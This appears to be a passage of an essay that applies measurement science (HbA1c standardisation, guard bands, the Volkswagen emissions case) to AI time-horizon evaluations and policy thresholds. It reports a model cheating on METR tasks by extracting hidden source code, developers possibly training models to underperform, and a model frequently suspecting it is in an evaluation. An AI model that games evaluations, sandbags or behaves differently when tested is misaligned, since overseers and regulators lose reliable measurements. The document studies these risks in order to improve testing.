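The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) later defined HbA1c exactly, by the place on the protein where the glucose attaches. Its reference method uses an enzyme to cut off the end of the protein chain, then counts the pieces with and without glucose. Chemists calibrate it with mixtures of the two purified forms. This method gives 5.3% for blood that gives 7% by the trial's method. By testing the same blood both ways, the two groups of laboratories found the relation

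trial-based % = 0.915 × IFCC % + 2.15.

They repeat the comparison regularly to check that the relation still holds. Laboratories write the IFCC result as 53 millimoles per mole instead of 5.3%, so that patients don't mistake a change of method for an improvement in their health.

A reference material can link two methods only if both respond to it as they do to patients' blood. Metrologists call this property commutability. Freeze-dried blood keeps well and is easy to post, but the processing alters it in ways that affect some methods' results. Suppose two laboratories use different methods that agree on every patient, but on a freeze-dried sample certified at 7%, the first method reads 7% and the second reads 8%. If both laboratories adjust their instruments to match the certified value, the second will start to report results that are too low for its patients, and the methods will no longer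 agree.

To test whether a reference material is commutable, chemists measure it and a few dozen patients' samples by both methods, then plot one method's results against the other's. The material is commutable if its results fall on the same line as the patients' results. Organisers of HbA1c comparisons generally prefer whole blood, fresh or frozen, because it is more likely to be commutable.

### What two AI evaluators might do differently

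AI evaluators have to choose a scaffold, and many programmers expected this choice to matter a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, while METR mostly uses two general ones, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct lets the model act, see what happened and act again. Triframe prompts for advice before each step, generates several actions, rates them and carries out the best.

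METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for the companies' scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Opus's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and the horizon barely changed.

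This result depended on METR reading transcripts of tasks on which the companies' scaffolds had done unexpectedly badly. METR found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained an extra space or line break. A laboratory that looked only at the final scores might have concluded that those scaffolds were worse. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using one scaffold for every model could put some at a disadvantage.

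Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to get the best out of a model, for example by rewording the instructions or giving it more time to reason. They call this elicitation. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises independent evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to mark every model's answers in the same way. It allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Two laboratories could follow this advice and still get different scores because one of them tried harder.

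The definition of the measurand therefore has to include the amount of elicitation. "The best this model can do" is hard to reproduce, since somebody may find a better prompt next month. Two laboratories can both measure what the model does with a named scaffold, a fixed budget and a week of tuning, much as two factories can both measure Rockwell hardness, which is defined by its test procedure.

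Two laboratories would also have to agree on which questions to use for tuning prompts. NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70–80% of a test and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score, so that evaluators don't fit their prompts to the questions they report on. If the laboratories keep back different questions, their final scores come from different tests.

The two laboratories may not even test quite the same model. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or limit how much text the model can take in. NAAIMES warns that these choices can materially change a model's capabilities. METR can use only hosts that don't retain its data, because most of its tasks are private. A laboratory without that restriction might choose a different host.

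The largest known effect comes from how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
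|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Two laboratories with identical data could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 24. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories might not get identical data.

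### WeirdML's longer horizons

For leading models in early 2026, horizons calculated from the WeirdML benchmark were three to almost four times as long as METR's. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's suite.

*WeirdML time horizons* uses four AI models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks, because WeirdML's creator couldn't afford to time people. The models' estimates sometimes differed from one another by more than a factor of ten. The creator had estimated the times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' estimates, which were three to eight times higher.

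Scaling all the times down to match brings the horizons close to METR's, which the creator calls "probably a coincidence". It also makes the results less consistent. GPT-5's horizon was already shorter with only the high target scores than with the low ones, and the scaling widens that gap. The doubling time changes much less than the horizons, from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

The tasks also differ, so this isn't a clean test of whether two laboratories agree. It is more like HbA1c testing before 1996, when laboratories used one name for measurements of different things. Timing a few researchers on some WeirdML tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the estimated times. Testing the same models on both suites would then show whether one equation can convert results between them, as it can for the two HbA1c methods.

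### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tested the same AI models in several joint exercises. The first, a pilot in late 2024, came closest to a key comparison. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same three benchmarks. They wanted to start working out how to do international testing.

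The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. But according to NIST, the US standards institute, they ran "separate but complementary tests", so the results can't show whether the two would have got the same results on the same tests. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' second exercise, on languages, people marked answers differently despite having detailed guides (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

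*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third and largest exercise. In one part, British, EU and Australian teams gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks. To make sure their set-ups were consistent, the teams first ran a common baseline with ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each team then changed some settings.

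Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and removing one of the tools had no significant effect because the models usually worked around its absence. The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by 39%.

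Faults in the tests also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A laboratory that corrected the file name would have given the same model a higher score.

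Seah and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but the model had no term for which institute ran the test. Their analysis therefore shows how much the settings matter, not how closely three laboratories with the same settings agree. A key comparison would publish a figure for that agreement.

### The case for building institutions first

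In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities for AI safety after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They conclude that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They call for research on metrology for AI, test procedures that different organisations can share, and secure facilities for outside evaluators. Ideally, these facilities would prevent evaluators from directly accessing a model's weights and developers from knowing which tests the evaluators ran. They expect better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins.

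This is mainly a research programme, and NPL argues that metrology institutes should carry it out. They don't sell AI, they are used to working with competing companies, and they already belong to an international system for comparing measurements. NPL suggests that they concentrate on work such as standard data sets and test methods, and leave routine checks on AI products to regulators and specialist organisations.

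The histories of the metre and of HbA1c testing support building institutions early. The 1875 treaty created the BIPM 14 years before the new prototypes were ready. The HbA1c programme had a network of laboratories before it had an exact definition of the molecule.

Independence is the strongest part of NPL's argument. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But it also says the public shouldn't treat this kind of evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. A national institute with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position.

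Governments have already done some of this work. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network of AI safety institutes changed its name and mandate to focus on measurement (CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*). NIST, the American metrology institute, has drafted a guide to automated testing and published work on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. Its AI centre supplied software for the joint hacking tests and wrote a paper with the British AI institute on analysing test logs.

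NAAIMES based its first guide on NIST's draft. The guide doesn't cover tests of agents or the interpretation of results, so it leaves out time horizons. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published around a NAAIMES meeting in Seoul, says agents will get particular attention in the next round of guidance.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to check that a model is working properly by comparing some early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to find a badly hosted model, but it would worry a metrologist because it could also pull evaluators' results towards the developer's. The rules of a key comparison would require them to submit their results before seeing anyone else's.

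### Can standards keep up with the models?

Formal standards take years, while AI companies release new models every few months. The network was founded in November 2024 and took 20 months to finish its first guide. Even at the older doubling time of seven months, time horizons grow about sevenfold in 20 months. By the time an international committee agrees on how to test an agent, the agents it had in mind will be out of date. NPL itself concedes that metrological rigour makes rapid development difficult, which supports this objection.

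However, laboratories can compare results before they have a formal standard. The HbA1c programme began three years after the trial's results came out and used a method that chemists knew was imperfect. Waiting for the exact definition would have left patients with incompatible results for several more years.

The procedure for comparing laboratories can also change much more slowly than the things they measure. The 1999 arrangement sets out how institutes should submit results, state uncertainties and publish differences, but not how to weigh a kilogram or measure a voltage. Institutes have used the same rules for very different measurements. AI evaluators could agree on such rules once and choose new models and tasks for each round.

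A comparison among several organisations would take longer than the one or two weeks METR usually spends on a single model. If it took a year, the published differences would describe models that few people still used. But the comparison would also expose faulty scoring programs and inconsistent rules on cheating, which are worth fixing whichever model comes next.

### A comparison that laboratories could run now

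Open-weight models are a natural choice for the shared item, because every laboratory can have an exact copy. An organiser might choose four, with horizons ranging from a few minutes to several hours, and publish a digital fingerprint of each file so that participants can confirm they have the right one. METR, a few of the government institutes and a university group could then test them in three ways:

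| Exercise | What all laboratories share | What each laboratory chooses | What a disagreement would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | Models, hosting software, tasks, scaffold, token budget and marking rules | Nothing | Faults in software or equipment |
| Own procedure | Models and tasks | Scaffold, prompts, token budget and marking rules | Effects of elicitation and scoring |
| Own tasks | Models only | Everything, including the people timed | Whether an hour means the same in each laboratory |

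If the laboratories use the same tasks, errors from the choice of tasks largely cancel out, as they do when METR tests two models on one suite. The laboratories could then detect differences far smaller than METR's interval for a single model.

Suppose five laboratories test a model with their own procedures and report horizons of 60, 72, 80, 88 and 150 minutes. The median is 80. If their stated uncertainties allow results to differ from the median by a factor of up to 1.4, the first four agree. The fifth differs by a factor of almost 1.9, so that laboratory has either made a mistake or left something out of its uncertainty budget. It might, for example, have counted cheating runs as successes. The organiser would publish all five results with the laboratories' names, including METR's.

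METR keeps most of its task suite private, so the organiser would need either partners that METR trusts with the tasks or a new set that everyone is prepared to retire afterwards. Timing people for the "own tasks" exercise would be the most expensive part, so that exercise could start with short tasks.

### Would open models be commutable with frontier models?

Laboratories that agree on an open-weight model might still disagree on the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Seah and colleagues warn that their results from two open models may not apply to larger, closed ones. Both models stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they had used a million. A stronger model might keep making progress for much longer, and then a difference in token budgets that didn't matter for the open models would change the result.

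Cheating is a bigger concern. If the shared model rarely cheats, laboratories with opposite rules on cheating will get nearly the same horizon for it. But if they then test GPT-5.6 Sol, one could report 11 hours and the other more than 270.

Laboratories may also have different access to a closed model. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version it called "railfree". A laboratory with only the public version would be testing something slightly different, and might find cheating harder to detect without the reasoning. Laboratories that have downloaded the same open model all have the same access.

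Evaluators can test commutability the way chemists do. Two laboratories would each measure perhaps ten closed models and ten open ones, then plot one laboratory's horizons against the other's. If the open models lie on the same line as the closed ones, they are suitable reference items for those two laboratories. If they don't, adjusting a laboratory's procedure to get the right answer on open models could make its results on frontier models less accurate. Laboratories would need to repeat the test as models change, because a new model might cheat in ways that older ones didn't.

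Another shared item, a new closed model, would come closer to what laboratories want to measure. Its developer could give several laboratories the same access for a few weeks before changing or withdrawing it. This would be like sending out fresh blood, which doesn't keep but behaves like patients' blood.

The other option is for an organiser to collect a few hundred transcripts of frontier models attempting tasks, including some with suspected cheating, and ask each laboratory to mark them independently. This would test how laboratories mark real model behaviour, but not their scaffolds or elicitation. NAAIMES already advises evaluators to keep full logs of their runs, so many of the transcripts should exist. The main obstacle would be getting permission from developers and the owners of private tasks to share the transcripts.

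## Can a policy threshold rest on such a unit?

Even if every laboratory got the same time horizon for an AI model, a regulator would still have to decide what to do when the result was close to a legal limit. Police forces and factory inspectors also face this problem, and metrologists have worked out how to write rules for it.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The JCGM's guide to conformity assessment covers the use of measurements to decide whether something meets a requirement. In one of its examples, a factory's waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. This tolerance limit applies to the true concentration, which nobody knows. An inspector has only a reading, so the regulator also needs an acceptance limit, the highest reading at which the water passes. The gap between the two limits is the guard band.

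Suppose the reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 ng/L. If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspector knew little about the water beforehand, the probability that it complies is

*P* = Φ((*L* − *y*)/*u*).

*L* is the tolerance limit, *y* the reading and *u* the standard uncertainty. The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A reading of 9.5 is one standard deviation under the limit, so the water has an 84% chance of complying. To be 95% sure, the inspector needs a reading of about 9.2 or lower, which is at least 1.64 standard deviations under the limit.

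The inspector can mistakenly pass water that breaks the limit or fail water that complies. The JCGM calls the chance of the first mistake the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. Moving the acceptance limit reduces one risk but increases the other, and only a better measurement reduces both.

| Decision rule | Highest reading that passes | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
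| Pass the water only if it is at least 95% likely to comply | 9.2 ng/L | The factory |
| Compare the reading directly with the limit | 10 ng/L | Both sides |
| Fail the water only if it is at least 95% likely to break the limit | 10.8 ng/L | People downstream |

German police give drivers the benefit of the doubt by deducting 3 km/h from measured speeds of up to 100 km/h. A regulator worried about mercury might reasonably do the opposite and add a margin to measured levels. The JCGM calls such choices "business or policy decisions" and doesn't try to settle them, but it defines a decision rule as a documented rule that describes how to account for measurement uncertainty.

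If the regulator knows how much harm each kind of error does, it can calculate which readings should fail. Suppose missing a breach does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The regulator should then fail the water whenever the chance of a breach is above 10%, which means any reading above about 9.4.

A law could treat AI in the same way, for instance by imposing extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a standard uncertainty of roughly 0.64 on a logarithmic scale. To be 95% sure that a model's time horizon is under 40 hours, a regulator would need a measurement below 14 hours, so Opus 4.6 would narrowly pass. If the regulator also counted the possible error shared by all the human reference times, the 14-hour limit would drop to 7 hours and Opus 4.6 would fail.

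At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the smaller guard band equals about five and a half months of progress and the larger about nine. Developers would have to take on the extra duties that long before their models actually reached 40 hours. If developers got the benefit of the doubt instead, the duties would begin only at a reading of 114 hours, or 228 hours with the larger uncertainty. METR's longest task takes a person about 200 hours, so METR couldn't reliably measure 228 hours.

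### Why laws use computing operations and revenue

Legislators have so far chosen quantities that are easier to measure than capability. The EU AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ training operations creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the figure, or of learning that a model will reach it. The Commission can also designate models below that figure.

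California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For a standard language model, it is about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took

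6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is over the European figure and under the American one. An auditor can check the result against records of how many chips ran and for how long. Under the Commission's guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30%. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth, much less than the guard band for a time horizon.

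Compute is a weak basis for a threshold because it is only one of the things that make a model capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for better algorithms and designs that get more out of each operation. Training compute also leaves out the time a model spends reasoning when somebody uses it, and the software scaffold around it. A newer model under the limit can therefore be more capable than an older one over it.

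Britain's car tax had a similar problem. From 1921 owners paid by "horsepower", which officials calculated from the number and width of the engine's cylinders. Anyone could check these with a ruler, but the formula ignored how far the pistons travelled, so British manufacturers built engines with long, narrow cylinders that produced more power than their tax rating implied. A compute limit similarly gives AI developers a reason to improve their models in ways that don't involve more training.

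Revenue is even easier to check, since accountants already audit it. It shows which companies can afford to comply but shows very little about what their models can do. A company's most capable model may earn nothing because only its own staff use it.

### Anthropic's threshold

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, Anthropic has tried to write a threshold for something closer to the danger itself, which is AI speeding up the development of AI. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says its latest model doesn't seem close to doing.

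The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and with what it would expect without AI's help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to further acceleration.

The policy distinguishes this from doubling the productivity of researchers, and the difference is large. Cotra works through it with a simple model:

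1. Suppose better algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of normal progress and more compute for the rest. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to two to three times.
2. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.
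3. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace, so the speedup has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. But a threshold of "AI doubles researchers' productivity" would probably have been met much earlier than one of "AI doubles progress", and readers could easily confuse the two.

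### Was progress twice as fast?

In a November 2026 assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, based partly on evidence redacted by Anthropic. METR said it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR doesn't state a confidence level for it. The 95% interval in the assessment is for a narrower result, the 1.9-fold acceleration in scores on Anthropic's own index, the AECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives that interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

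The confidence level matters because it determines the guard band. If 1.3 to 3 were a 95% interval, the standard uncertainty would be ln(3/1.3)/3.92, or about 0.21 on a logarithmic scale. Being 95% sure which side of 2 the true pace is on would take an estimate 1.64 times that far away, a factor of about 1.4. METR's "would not have surprised" could just as well mean an 80% interval, and then the guard band is wider:

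| How to read the uncertainty | Estimate needed to show progress had doubled | Estimate needed to show it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval | Above 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval | Above 3.4 | Below 1.2 |
| AECI's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8 | Above 2.6 | Below 1.5 |

METR's estimate of about 2 is in the middle of the undecided range on every reading. Even if the true pace were 2.2, METR would have to reduce the uncertainty in the first row to about a quarter of its size to show that the pace was above 2.

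The third row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of unequal steps again. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier models scored lower than they should have, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

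The answer also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, its later progress looks faster by comparison. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, so the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI. The current pace is then twice the old one but only about 1.7 times what it would be today without AI. Two careful people could measure the same progress and disagree about whether it met the threshold because they used different baselines.

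Anthropic's own reports show what happens without a guard band. Its public risk report in August said the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, which is far too close to 2 to measure the difference. Brinsa reports that the private version also called it plausible that the overall figure was above 2, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

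METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

If Anthropic had to show that it was below the threshold, it would have needed to act earlier. On the first reading in the table, any estimate above 1.4 would have triggered the rule. Mowshowitz recalls that the report accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September already put the speedup at 1.5 or more. If METR or a regulator had to show that Anthropic was above the threshold, even November's estimate wouldn't have been enough.

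### Acting on a forecast

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

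Forecasts are worth allowing because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. On 2 November Anthropic added to its prospectus that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The EU's requirement to report a model that *will* reach 10²⁵ operations is also meant to give advance notice, but a developer can calculate the operations in a planned training run much more accurately than it can predict the pace of next year's research.

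"Expect" works like a guard band because it lets Anthropic act before the measured pace is clearly above 2. But outsiders can't tell how wide this band is. As Zinner notes, the filing names no models and gives neither a size nor a date for the expected acceleration. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but couldn't publish them. A rule that met the JCGM's definition would state how likely the doubling has to be, and over what period. Anthropic could then record its forecasts in advance, so an auditor could later check whether they were accurate.

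The harm from acting too soon also depends on what the threshold triggers. Zinner lists plans for recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more research on security and alignment. These are expensive, but they don't require Anthropic to stop training models. If a false alarm leads only to unnecessary monitoring, while a missed acceleration leaves people unable to follow what the company's AI systems are doing, the threshold should trigger even when the probability of acceleration is well below 50%. If a missed acceleration is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio used in the mercury example, then on the first reading of METR's range Anthropic should have acted at an estimate of about 1.5. A threshold that required a company to stop training would justify a narrower guard band, because a false alarm would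 do much more harm.

### Cars that recognised the test

A guard band protects against honest error, but not against somebody who changes the result on purpose. In the 2000s Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test. In the laboratory the car ran on rollers, so its wheels turned while the steering wheel stayed still. When the software detected this and other signs of a test, it switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

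The laboratories' instruments were accurate and traceable, and the cars were clean while on the rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem in 2014 by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them around. California's regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

After the fraud, the European Union added road tests. Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's, so officials had to decide whether a car that measured over the limit could still pass. From 2017 the Commission let new types of diesel car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times, with the extra 0.43 as an allowance for measurement error. Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court, arguing that this relaxed the limit. They won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no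 right to bring the case.

AI developers could influence a test without writing any special software. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of 2025's best models. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and METR had published descriptions of their topics. A company could train its model on similar problems and get a longer horizon without improving it much at other work. It might do so by accident, since companies already want their models to be good at these subjects.

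A researcher on the original METR paper replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons. METR's staff disagreed with the essay's further suggestion that the shape of the fitted curve produces the exponential trend. One of them fitted a different curve and still got exponential growth, and the essay's author largely accepted this.

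The essay is about companies that want a high score. A legal limit would give them a reason to want a low one, just as Volkswagen wanted low emissions readings. A small drop in performance might be enough, since a single task could shift a strong model's horizon by hours. A developer could train a model to do slightly worse on long tasks, or not try very hard to get the best out of it.

A model may also behave differently in a test without anyone at the company intending it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so the result doesn't show that the model hides its abilities. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without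 changing its behavior.

The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model also suspects a test during ordinary work. Volkswagen's software was useful to the company because it could tell the laboratory from the road. If a model suspects a test everywhere, that suspicion would not make it behave better in evaluations than in real use. But a model that suspects a test in 96% of evaluations and 2% of real tasks could behave better mainly when tested, as the cars did, so evaluators need to measure both rates.

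### Making tests harder to game

METR keeps most of its tasks private, which stops developers from training on the answers. Keeping tasks private does much less to stop them from training on the same kinds of problem, as the essay describes. It also doesn't prevent a model from recognising a test, because an artificial task can look artificial even to a model that has never seen it.

Independent testers can look for problems that a company would prefer not to find. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was very low, and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

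Their independence has limits, however. For the acceleration assessment, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An earlier review of another part of the August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

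The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone can borrow or rent one. But an unreleased AI model exists only on its developer's computers. METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models for the acceleration assessment, and relied on records and interviews. A regulator that wanted the equivalent of a road test would need a legal right to examine how models behave in the company's real work.

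Using several measures at once makes it harder to manipulate the result. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR reviewed these, then ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. But the scores, answers and interview are less independent of one another than they appear, because they all came from Anthropic.

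A law that uses several measures must also specify how to combine them. Suppose each of three tests catches 80% of the models over a limit and wrongly flags 5% of those under it, and the tests' errors are independent. If a flag from any one test is enough, the law catches over 99% of the models over the limit but wrongly flags about 14% of the others. If all three tests must flag a model, the law wrongly flags almost none but catches only 51% of those over the limit. A model that can recognise tests might evade detection by all three, in which case the extra tests add little.

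When a patient has no symptoms of diabetes, doctors usually confirm an HbA1c result of 6.5% or more with a second test before diagnosing the disease. Legislators could likewise let any one AI measure trigger closer inspection and light precautions, but require confirmation from a different kind of evidence before imposing the most burdensome duties. The precautions would need to start at once, because AI systems could improve a great deal during confirmation.
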